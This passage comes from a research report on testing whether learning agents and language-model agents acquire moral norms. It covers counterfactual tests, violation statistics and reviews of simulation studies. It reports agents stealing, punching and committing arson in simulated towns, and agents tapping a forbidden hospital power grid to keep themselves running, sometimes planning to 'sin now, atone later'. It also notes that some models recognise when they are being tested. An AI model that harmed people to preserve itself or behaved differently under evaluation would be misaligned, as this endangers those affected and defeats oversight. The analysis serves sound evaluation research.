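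2. Score every agent by measures that suit several moral theories. The utilitarian agents should get a violation count and the rule-based agents a total payoff, alongside equality and the worst-off agent's payoff. Mark any measure that an agent trained on.
3. Publish each norm's score separately and in natural units, such as deaths or thefts per encounter, before combining anything into one number.
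4. Include a random agent and one trained only on the task reward. An agent that does nothing is worth adding, since doing nothing scored 0.995 in the trolley example.
5. Report the result of every training run, including failed ones, and give a reason for each exclusion.

If one kind of agent does best on every measure, people with quite different moral views can agree that it behaved better in that world. More often, each kind will do best on the measure closest to its own reward. Averaging the measures would hide this disagreement, so researchers should report which moral priorities favour which agent. MoralityGym makes this easy because Rosen and colleagues have published the separate norm scores. The overall score is a weighted average of these, so a reader who ranks the norms differently can recalculate it without training new agents.

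## Testing whether the agent learned a norm

An agent that scores well in the conditions it trained in supports only the behaviour claim, no matter how carefully the researchers chose their measures. To support the stronger claims, they have to change those conditions and see what the agent does.

Take the harvest agent that stopped taking from neighbours who have less. Suppose that during its training some of the other agents fired a beam at thieves, and that most of the poorer neighbours happened to be short. At least three hypotheses explain its restraint:

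- It has a habit. It responds in a fixed way to features that went along with poverty in training, such as being short, whatever the consequences are now.
- It fears sanctions, in the sense that it expects taking to bring a costly shot from the beam.
- It follows a norm. It spares any neighbour who has less, even at some cost to itself, and punishes agents that don't.

### What each hypothesis predicts

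| Change in the test | Habit | Fear of sanctions | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The punishers are gone | keeps sparing the poor | starts taking | keeps sparing the poor |
| Stolen berries are worth more | keeps sparing the poor | takes once the gain exceeds the expected punishment | keeps sparing the poor, at least until the cost is very high |
| The poor neighbours are tall | may start taking | keeps sparing them if the punishers still protect them | keeps sparing them |
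| Another agent takes from a poorer neighbour | does nothing | does nothing, unless punishing pays | punishes the thief, even at a cost |

Removing the punishers or making theft more profitable exposes an agent that merely fears sanctions. Neither change distinguishes a habit from a norm, because an agent with either should behave as before. Making the poor neighbours tall exposes the habit but doesn't distinguish fear of sanctions from a norm. A researcher therefore needs to run both kinds of test on the same agent.

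The test with another thief looks the most decisive, but its value depends on what the agent earned by punishing before the test. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, gave agents an incentive to punish anyone who broke a taboo, and Vinitsky and colleagues gave theirs a motive to punish along with the group. An agent with such an incentive will fire at thieves even if it cares only about its own reward. In the test, the agent should earn nothing by punishing and should lose something, such as health.

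It helps to calculate the predictions beforehand. Suppose a stolen berry is worth 1 point, and a thief has a 50% chance of being shot, in which case it loses 4 points. The expected punishment is 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, so an agent deterred only by punishment should start stealing once a berry is worth more than 2 points. If it still doesn't steal from the poor when a berry is worth 5 points, something other than this punishment is stopping it.

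All of this assumes that the agent can notice the change. Researchers usually stop the agent's learning before a test, so it can respond only to what it observes during the test. If a broken beam looks like a working one, a fearful agent will keep sparing the poor, and the researcher may mistake its fear for a norm. Letting the agent continue to learn may not help, because an agent that never steals never finds out that theft has become safe. It would be better to put a light on each beam to show whether it works, and to teach the agent what the light means through another offence, such as trespassing. The researcher could then switch the lights off and see whether the agent steals.

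Even a clear result can have two explanations. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), which studies how agents infer a group's rules from what others do, points out that sanctions provide evidence that a norm exists as well as a motive to comply with it. An agent that starts taking when the punishers disappear may no longer expect punishment, or it may have concluded that the group has dropped the rule. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by leaving the punishers in place with beams that flash but do no harm.

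Researchers should also check for norm avoidance, where an agent makes a norm inapplicable to get around it. If the norm forbids taking berries from a neighbour who has less, a harvest agent might eat all its own berries just before meeting a neighbour and then take what the neighbour is carrying. Alcaraz used test cases that differ in whether the agent or something else makes the norm inapplicable, and in whether the agent could have reached its goal while fully complying. In the harvest world, researchers could compare agents that emptied their own stores with agents that lost their berries by accident.

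### Helping as the cost rises

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, ran a test of this kind on reinforcement learners. They begin with someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. We could find out what motivates the volunteer by sending the date to work elsewhere, or making the shifts longer, and seeing whether the volunteer keeps turning up. Psychologists use similar methods on animals to distinguish purposive actions from habits, since only a purposive action stops when it no longer brings a reward.

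In their simulation, a tall agent can pick and digest any fruit. A short agent can reach only shrubs, fails in 70% of its attempts to grasp fruit there, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't tell yellow from red, so the short one has to signal by trying to pick what it wants. Helping means picking that fruit and dropping it for the short agent. To make helping a greater sacrifice, the researchers put a desert, where the tall agent can't eat, between the yellow fruit and the red fruit.

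They trained the agents on deserts up to 15 units wide and tested them on widths up to 20, including some intermediate widths not seen in training. The agents' weights were fixed during the test, but each agent had a memory and had trained on many widths, so it could adapt to the one it faced. Each tall agent lost reward whenever it was ahead of the short one, and a setting β determined how much. As the desert grew, the agent with β = 0.75 kept helping more than the one with 0.5, and the one with 0.25 stopped once helping required any sacrifice.

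This is a good demonstration of the method, but Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agents' morality. They required an agent to be less sensitive to cost when the behaviour matters morally, and still to respond to cost when it doesn't. They tested only the first requirement, using helping as the behaviour. The most helpful agent may simply have been inflexible, and the researchers doubt that it would have behaved differently if the short agent had not been there.

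The amount of reward the agent gives up also needs checking. In the printed formula, the penalty depends on a running total of food that fades by only 2.5% per step. Over time, one point of food can therefore add up to 1 / 0.025 = 40 points of penalised advantage, which reduces the tall agent's reward by 10 points at β = 0.25 if it stays ahead throughout. An agent that is well ahead has little reason to eat, so it may give up less reward by walking through a desert than it appears to.

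### Victims who look different

Reinforcement learners can behave consistently in new conditions without having learned anything like a norm. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to walk to an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in the training determined these choices. Yet when they gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

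Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. An agent trained on a second object kept some of its preference for the first object's features. Similarly, a harvest agent that had learned to keep away from short neighbours, perhaps to avoid collisions, might still spare them long after collisions stopped being a risk. Researchers should therefore vary height, colour, location and wealth separately, and examine everything the agent learned earlier.

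Repeating a test doesn't help if the hypotheses predict the same result. Ten thousand more encounters with short, poor neighbours would not show which hypothesis is right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained a simulated mouse in several games. In two of them, every training method did well on levels where the intended goal and a simpler substitute led to the same behaviour, so the paper relies on levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

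A failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learned the wrong norm, because it may just be unable to cope with the new conditions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reserves the term "goal misgeneralisation" for agents that keep their abilities in new conditions but pursue a different goal. If a harvest agent takes from tall, poor neighbours, the researcher should check that it can still find berries and get around the map. If it wanders at random and sometimes takes a neighbour's berries by chance, its behaviour gives little evidence about its norms.

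### What behaviour cannot settle

An agent that passes all four tests might still not have learned a norm. It might have a very broad habit that responds to relative wealth instead of height and includes firing at thieves. It might expect the punishers to come back. Or it might be responding to wealth rather than theft, like the inequality-averse agents discussed earlier. Each of these explanations suggests a further test, but if the test rules an explanation out, anyone can amend it to fit the new result.

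By this report's definition, a habit that covers every relevant case and includes enforcement is a norm, so part of this dispute is only about words. The open questions are how the agent will act in untested conditions and why it complies.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that past behaviour sometimes can't settle the first question. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It knows how often each one works and how the results go together with blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it on patients whose blood pressure is artificially improved by a second drug. The researchers describe two beliefs the AI could hold about how its treatments work. Both fit everything observed so far:

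| Chance of a good result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed so far | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, on the first belief | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, on the other belief | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first belief will choose B for these patients, and one with the second will choose A. Watching an AI treat ordinary patients can't show which belief it holds, however long we watch. Behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, especially when the new condition was already common in training. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

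Their proofs apply to agents that act as if they were maximising utility according to a model of the world. A simple Q-learner may have no such model, and researchers can read its whole table, but the table gives only the expected reward of each action. An entry of −5 for taking a berry looks the same whether the agent learned it from another agent's beam or from a penalty for harming the poor.

### Holding on to moral rules when the data change

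A system that learns morality only from examples depends on what *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) calls epistemic luck. If the examples are good, the system ends up with true moral beliefs, but bad examples would have taught it the opposite just as easily. Olson proposes to measure this dependence by giving the system bad examples.

The proposal adapts a questionnaire from developmental psychology. Even young children distinguish moral rules, such as not hurting people, from conventions, such as what to wear. They tend to say that a moral rule holds in other places too, and depends less on what an authority permits. Olson's version for machines works as follows:

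1. Train the system on situations with correct labels, such as "you should not hit others with a bat", and ask whether each act is permissible. The system may answer "uncertain".
2. Train it again with the labels reversed, adding false exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop".
3. Repeat the questions. Its answers about conventions should now be different, and its answers about moral rules should be the same.
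4. Trace the system's justifications. Those for moral rules should end in a basic moral principle, and those for conventions should not.

The conventions are a useful control. Without them, a system that had merely stopped learning would pass.

An ordinary Q-learner would fail this test. Suppose it has learned a value of −5 for stealing from the poor, and the researchers now reward the act with 5 points. With a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring future rewards, the value after n more thefts is 5 − 10 × 0.99ⁿ. It becomes positive at the 69th theft, and the value for breaking a convention would change just as quickly. The researchers have to make the agent try the act, because an agent that always avoids theft would seem to pass only because it never received the new reward. This test differs from the earlier reversal check, which trains fresh agents.

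Olson reports no results. A more basic difficulty is that a system can pass the test only if it has some principles that data can't overturn, and its designers have to choose them. Olson takes seriously the objection that this only gives the designers a higher status than other people who might influence the system. If the designers choose bad principles, the same firmness that protects a good agent from corruption could make this one resist correction.

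Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, set almost the opposite requirement, that a trained agent should adopt new moral principles when it moves to a different society. An agent that came to approve of harming people after living among people who approved of it would meet this requirement and fail Olson's test. Which result is better depends on which society was right, and neither test can determine that.

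### Comparing agents with people

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test in 2000. A judge questions a person and a machine about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. This avoids deciding which moral theory is correct, but it favours machines that talk well. So they also considered a comparative version, in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did and say which behaved less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the person.

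Language models can already do well by the comparative standard. The Decoder reports a study in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged that of GPT-4o, now an old model, more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* argues that reinforcement learning could also produce agents that pass, and describes a grid world in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. That paper is closer to the harvest case, where judges would have to compare what agents do.

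Anderson and Anderson use experts as the standard. Their program GenEth works out ethical principles through a dialogue with ethicists, and their "Ethical Turing Test" compares the resulting answers with ethicists' answers. The test is a reasonable check that the program has applied the ethicists' judgements correctly to new cases. It is weaker evidence that the judgements are right, because ethicists supplied them.

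*Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) rejects imitation as a basis for evaluation. A machine may pass by deceiving the judges, or give acceptable answers for poor reasons. Imitation can also set too low a standard. A rescue robot that can see through smoke should find more people than a human rescuer would, so matching the human would be a failure. Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification, which requires designers to build systems whose decisions explicitly represent norms and can be inspected.

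The harvest agent shows why their objection matters. Judges comparing its record with a human player's would see an agent that walks past poor neighbours without taking anything, and the record would look the same whether the agent had a habit, feared the beam or followed a norm.

### Responding to the right reasons

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's knowledge of a language and their use of it. Haas and colleagues want to test competence partly because it helps to predict future behaviour. Their main worry is the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates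 moral reasoning without understanding it.

Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that a test should change both details that matter morally and details that don't, and see which ones affect the answer. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The test should also use new questions, because the standard ones and commentary on them are already in models' training data.

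The same method works for agents that can't speak. In the harvest world, researchers could vary whether the neighbour has less and whether it offered the berries, which both seem morally relevant. They could also vary the neighbour's colour and the time of day, which seem irrelevant. A competent agent should respond only to the relevant changes. But the researchers must decide which changes are relevant, and moral theories disagree about this. For example, someone who believes in property rights may care much more than an egalitarian about how a rich neighbour acquired its berries.

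In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divide language models' moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. They did this because most earlier tests gave models the relevant features and scored only the verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that such studies have overstated the models' failures. When leading models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses, their schemes covered 83–89% of the considerations in human-written ones. This is good evidence that the models can identify relevant considerations, but it doesn't show that they would act on them.

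One way to connect reasons to actions is to build them into the agent's design. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz describes an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people who have already fallen in. Its reasoning unit contains rules that lead from facts to obligations unless a stronger reason overrides them:

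- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

The agent learns these rules from a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds that rule. It learns which of two conflicting obligations takes priority in the same way. A separate component then makes the agent comply. For the ban on pushing, this can be a filter that blocks forbidden moves, and for rescues it is a neural network trained to carry them out.

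An inspector can therefore see which fact led to which obligation. In the harvest world, the inspector could tell whether the agent spared a neighbour for being poor or for being short, but not whether the reason was a good one. If the judge taught the agent to spare only tall neighbours, the unit would record that reason just as clearly. Dargasz suggests that pushing someone off the bridge to rescue a drowning person could be sound reasoning if the agent had learned that priority, which many people would dispute. The thesis also discusses the objection that this kind of reasoning neglects consequences and how likely they are. For example, a rule to attempt a rescue doesn't distinguish a 90% chance of success from a 1% chance.

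### What a proof covers

Explicit rules allow a stronger check. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues studied agents that choose between explicit plans, including unmanned aircraft. The designer ranks the ethical principles that a plan could violate. If every available plan violates a principle, the agent should choose the least bad plan by that ranking. To prove that the agent does this, the researchers used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system within a given model.

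For a harvest agent with a small Q-table, a similar proof is easy. A program can check every state in which a poorer neighbour is within reach to see whether taking its berries ever has the highest value. If it never does, and the agent has stopped learning and no longer acts at random, the agent will never take from a poorer neighbour. Testing can't guarantee this. For a large neural network, the number of possible inputs makes the same proof much harder.

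Such a proof shows that the agent conforms to its specification, but only to the extent that the model of the world is accurate. If "poorer" means a lower number on a health display and the display is faulty, the agent can rob a starving neighbour without contradicting the proof. The proof also covers only what someone specified, so a harvest agent might never take berries from the poor but still block their path to the trees.

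A proof that an agent meets its specification cannot show that the specification is right. Dennis and Fisher's method would work equally well if the designer had ranked property above human life. Shaw and colleagues point out that an action can be proved moral only relative to some ethical theory, and theories such as Kant's and Mill's sometimes conflict. The proof also cannot reveal the agent's motives, because it would be valid whether the agent's table came from habit, sanctions or a moral reward.

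### When no violation has turned up

If a proof isn't possible, researchers can run many episodes and count violations. Suppose they run 1,000 independent episodes and find none. If the true chance of a violation in each episode is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

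So the agent could still violate the norm in up to about 0.3% of episodes. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the researchers would need about 300,000 episodes without a violation.

Choosing the best of several agents weakens the result, because one of them may have had a clean record by luck. Shaw and colleagues give a standard formula from learning theory for the number of samples m needed to keep the error rate below ε:

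$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| - \ln\delta\right)$$

Here |H| is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With one agent and δ = 0.05, 1,000 episodes again give a limit of about 0.3%. If the researchers test 20 agents and pick one that had no violations, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

The episodes also have to be independent. If neither the agent nor the world contains any randomness, running the same starting position 1,000 times gives the same result every time and counts as one episode. A clean record for one trained agent also doesn't show that the training method is reliable. If researchers train ten agents and none learns to steal, up to 26% of future training runs could still produce an agent that steals, at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

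The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 1% of the 1,000 episodes were droughts, the agent faced only ten of them, so it could still steal in up to 26% of droughts. If the test included no droughts, the result puts no limit on how often the agent steals in one. Researchers should therefore test rare but dangerous conditions separately, with enough episodes of each. Some language models can recognise that they are in a test, so even a simulated drought may not show what such an agent would do in a real one.

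## Testing agents built on language models

A language model placed in the harvest world might leave a starving neighbour's berries alone on its first move, before any of its actions has had an outcome. Unlike an untrained Q-learner, it has already learned from human writing about theft. When such an agent behaves well, it may be recalling a norm that humans worked out, and may have learned nothing from the experiment.

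Agents of this kind can also learn in two ways. Researchers can fine-tune the model, which changes its weights, or leave the weights alone and let a record of past events build up in the prompt or in a memory that the agent can search. The simulated societies below all use the second method. Their agents "learned from outcomes" only in the sense that the record changed what they did later, and deleting it would remove what they had learned.

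### Separating recall from learning

The cheapest control is to write down what the agents do before they have seen any outcomes. A researcher can then run a second group whose members never find out what happens to the neighbours they take from. Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Thefts in the first 100 encounters | Thefts in the last 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
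| Agents see what happens to their neighbours | 12 | 4 |
| Agents don't see it | 12 | 5 |

Neither group stole much at the start, and most of the later improvement happened without the outcomes. Seeing what happened to the neighbours made a difference of one theft in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Reporting only the fall from 12 to 4 would make the whole improvement look like an effect of the outcomes.

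Another control is to describe the world in unfamiliar terms, such as tokens, counters and units instead of berries, hunger and neighbours, with the payoffs unchanged. If theft then becomes common, the moral wording was probably deterring it. But this control can also remove the information that makes theft wrong. Taking a token from "unit 7" may not be wrong if nothing suggests that unit 7 can come to harm, just as taking an opponent's chess piece isn't theft. A capable model may also recognise the dilemma despite the new wording, since textbooks present the same dilemmas in many forms.

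An agent is less likely to recall an invented norm from its training text. Suppose a group punishes anyone who picks fruit while facing north. Probably no human text defends this rule, so an agent that comes to obey it has almost certainly learned it during the experiment. That would show that the agent can learn a norm from sanctions, but not that it learned its ordinary ethical norms the same way.

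A more informative test would make outcomes conflict with a norm the model already knows. In one version of the harvest world, shared berries could carry a disease that kills whoever receives them. An agent guided by outcomes should stop sharing once its neighbours start to die, while an agent repeating norms of generosity from its training text may continue.

Researchers could also fine-tune models toward different ethical theories and give each its own copy of the same world. If outcomes shape their conduct, the models should behave more alike over time. If their behavior continues to differ as much as it did at the start, their earlier training probably still determines what they do.

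### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World*, a report by the company Emergence AI, describes five simulated towns that each ran for 15 days. Each town had ten agents, with jobs such as engineer or conflict mediator, and more than 40 places to visit. The agents had to earn energy to stay alive, and they could pass laws by a 70% vote. The towns differed only in the language model behind the agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5 Mini, or a mixture of all four.

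The accompanying paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), reports that every agent received explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. These appeared in a town constitution, in the agents' standing instructions and in the descriptions of the forbidden tools. The towns can therefore show how well agents follow rules they are given, but not whether they would have arrived at those rules themselves.

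The crime figures count punches, thefts and arson attacks that succeeded. The last column below divides the crimes by the maximum number of days the agents could have lived, so it gives a minimum crime rate for any town where agents died early.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Crimes per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0 | at least 0.03 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | at least 4.6 |
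| Mixed | 352 | 3 | at least 2.3 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 4.6 |

The GPT-5 Mini town ranks a close second to the Claude town on violations alone, but its agents failed to do what they needed to survive, and all ten died within seven days. Agents in these towns can die only by running out of energy or losing a vote on their removal. The GPT-5 Mini agents never cast a vote, so all ten must have run out of energy.

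An agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing, and none of the rules the paper lists required anyone to feed a neighbour. The Grok town's crime count is misleading for a related reason. It had far fewer crimes than the Gemini town because all its agents were dead after about four days, and until then its crime rate was at least as high.

Survival is no better as a single measure, because the Claude town scored the same on it as a town that had 683 crimes. Counting survivors also groups together very different kinds of death. For example, one agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

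The mixed town is the hardest to interpret. Crime there rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had become saturated or that the agents had developed some restraint, but Emergence AI dates the plateau to the deaths of seven of the ten agents. Those deaths cut the number of possible pairs of attacker and victim from 90 to 6, so punches and thefts would probably have become much rarer even if none of the survivors had changed.

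The agents running on Claude committed no crimes in their own town but did commit some in the mixed one. This counts against the persistence claim for these agents, since their behaviour got worse when their neighbours changed. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. That is plausible, but the agents may instead have been retaliating, or may have run short of energy because others had robbed them. Researchers could check by surrounding Claude agents with thieves that rob only one another. If the Claude agents still started to steal, imitation would be the better explanation.

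The company says it ran each town several times with similar overall results, but its figures come from one run per town. It also says it makes no causal claims about the models.

### Which moral types survive

Some of the deaths in the GPT-5 Mini town may reflect the design of the town, so starvation there does not prove that the model is unable to look after itself. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the same model to simulate a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. In the basic version of the simulation, the band grew from eight members to an average of twelve. These agents received a handbook explaining how their world worked, whereas the agents in the towns had to discover many of their tools by exploring.

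The hunter-gatherers can pick plants safely or hunt dangerous animals together. They can also share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. A prompt gives each agent one of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, although they do reproduce. Kin-focused agents also care about relatives, reciprocal agents about those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents about everyone. Children inherit their parents' type. Each run starts with two agents of each type, and the table shows in how many runs each type still had living members at step 80.

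| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues say that each agent follows the disposition in its prompt and that only the changes in the population are emergent, so no agent worked out a morality itself. The study instead tests which preset moralities last when agents compete to survive. Over all 20 runs, the more cooperative types lasted best.

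The paper's table does not fully support some of its conclusions. The paper describes selfish agents as strongly disfavoured in every setting, but in the baseline they survived as often as reciprocal agents, and in two other settings they survived when kin-focused agents did not. The paper also argues that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, and gives the setting with less time to talk as one of its two examples. In that setting, however, reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two.

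The samples are small too. Universal agents survived in half of the baseline runs and in all four runs with hidden types. If hiding the types made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still turn up by chance about 14% of the time:

$$\binom{8}{4} \Big/ \binom{12}{4} = \frac{70}{495} \approx 0.14$$

Kin-focused agents survived in six of eight baseline runs but in none of the four runs with scarce food. The same calculation gives about 3% for this difference, which is better evidence of a real effect, but a few more runs could change that conclusion.

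The model's prior knowledge may explain some of what looks like discovery. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that these would never help them and were dangerous rivals. This could be a real consequence of selfishness, but selfish characters also behave this way in many stories, and a model given the word "selfish" may be imitating them. The researchers repeated the baseline with two other language models and again found that kin-focused agents did best, but those models probably learned from many of the same stories. A stronger check would replace the descriptions of character with numbers, such as how much weight to give another agent's health.

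Survival doesn't make a type of agent morally better, because facts about what happens don't by themselves establish what ought to happen. In the baseline, for example, kin-focused agents did well partly by accepting help from universal agents and using what they saved to help their own children.

### Guilt messages and memory

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) compares moral instructions with feedback that arrives after an agent has acted. Four copies of one language model must survive 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or tap a grid that supplies human hospitals and homes. Tapping the grid yields 10 units, but each agent is told in its prompt that doing so is forbidden and harms people. In the hardest setting, all four agents survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two settings,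 they start with enough power to survive without taking any.

The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, while groups running on Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. Only about half of the agents that behaved ethically survived, although they could all have lived by cooperating. The GPT-5 Mini town also had a clean record and many avoidable deaths.

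The researchers then gave two of the worst-behaved agents a simple imitation of conscience. Each tap raised a "cortisol" score, and once the score was high enough, the next description of the agent's situation included a statement that it felt guilty. Giving power away raised an "endorphin" score, which produced a message about satisfaction. In another version, the agent also kept a dated note of each tap and the guilt that followed. For comparison, another group had the moral and emotional directives in its prompt from the start. The table gives the average number of taps per run.

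| Model and power supply | Instructions in the prompt | Feedback | Feedback and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, medium | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medium | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Feedback with memory produced the fewest violations in five of the six cases. Feedback alone did far better than instructions in only one case, Qwen with scarce power, and it did worse than instructions for both models when power was plentiful. Adding memory to feedback reduced violations in every case, but no group had both instructions and memory. A plain note such as "you tapped the grid on turn 4" might have helped the instructed agents just as much.

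These agents are also not learning ethics from outcomes, because the guilt message follows the act of tapping, whatever happens to the hospitals, and the designers wrote its verdict. The message is closer to a moral instruction given after the act. Mohammadi and Yavari report that agents apologised and made amends without any explicit instruction, but the message includes the words "an impulse to rectify my mistake". To test learning from outcomes, the researchers could tell the agent only that a hospital had lost power and let it draw its own conclusions.

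Late feedback cannot prevent the first offence. In the version with memory, Qwen agents with scarce power made 3.9 taps per run, or about one for each of the four agents, with a standard deviation of 0.32. If there were ten runs, as the published survival figures suggest, those numbers fit nine runs with four taps and one with three. A single tap provides four times the power an agent needs from the battery, so an agent could break the rule once, receive its guilt message and live comfortably to the end. The researchers criticise the instructed agents for planning to "sin now, atone later", but the agents with a conscience may have done much the same without planning it.

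### Training one model on different ethics

Fine-tuning is closer to Q-learning, because the reward changes the model itself. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using rule-based and outcome-based moral rewards. They showed that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games.

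Starting with a selfish model is a good control because its later cooperation can't just be behavior it showed all along. But the reward may have restored cooperative behavior learned from the original training text instead of teaching something new. The most useful transfer test would again be a game in which the two rewards favor different actions.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, came closer to such a test by training copies of one small model, Mistral 7B, on four "constitutions", which are written statements of principles that guide a model's training. One was consequentialist, one deontological and one based on virtue ethics. The fourth, called subordinate, required the model to accept human authority and serve goals set by humans.

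The training went as follows:

1. The researchers made a version of the model that was helpful but had no safety training. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the test requests.
2. A much larger model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests according to one of the constitutions.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.
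4. For "broad" training, the 500 rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm. For "narrow" training, they all concerned harassment or all concerned illegal acts.

Even narrow training made the models much safer in general. The least successful narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. But the ranking of the constitutions changed with the training data. After broad training, the virtue model was the safest overall, the consequentialist and deontological models were about equal, and the subordinate model was the least safe. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest. When the researchers tested narrow models on misinformation, which they had removed from the training data, the consequentialist model did worse than the virtue and deontological models. The constitution that does best on cases like those in training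 may therefore not do best on new kinds of cases.

The researchers also asked the models whether they endorsed various moral statements, for example that one should follow rules even when this causes more harm. Narrowly trained consequentialist models leaned towards utilitarian statements, and deontological models towards statements about duty. This is striking because their training consisted of answers to requests about harassment or crime, and nearly everyone agrees on how to answer such requests. The models seem to have learned the theory behind the answers as well as the answers.

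Del Pinal and colleagues explain this by proposing that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning mainly selects one of them. If that is right, training on 500 answers about harassment selected a utilitarian character the model could already imitate, rather than teaching it utilitarianism. The virtue model is the clearest case of prior knowledge obscuring the effect of training. It scored highly on virtue ethics, but so did the original model before exposure to any constitution, and the researchers accept that this makes virtue a poor test of what the training changed.

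The persona results have other limits. A model can agree with a statement about consequences without acting on it, and the rewritten answers may have contained much of each theory's vocabulary, which a model could learn to repeat. The overall persona score is also based on rankings, so a model that barely beats the others gets the same score as one that beats them easily. The researchers could fairly easily add a behavioural test. They could have the consequentialist and deontological models play the modified Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator raises the total payoff, and see whether only the consequentialist model defects.

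Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar question about transfer in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in one of their tests improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour, as one would expect if it had learned a habit. Training it to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better, and reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to almost nothing. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped.

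These results are encouraging signs that good behaviour can last in new situations. They offer little support for the claim that agents can derive ethics from outcomes, because the methods that carried over relied on advice, principles and stories, which already contain moral content.

### When responsibility is shared

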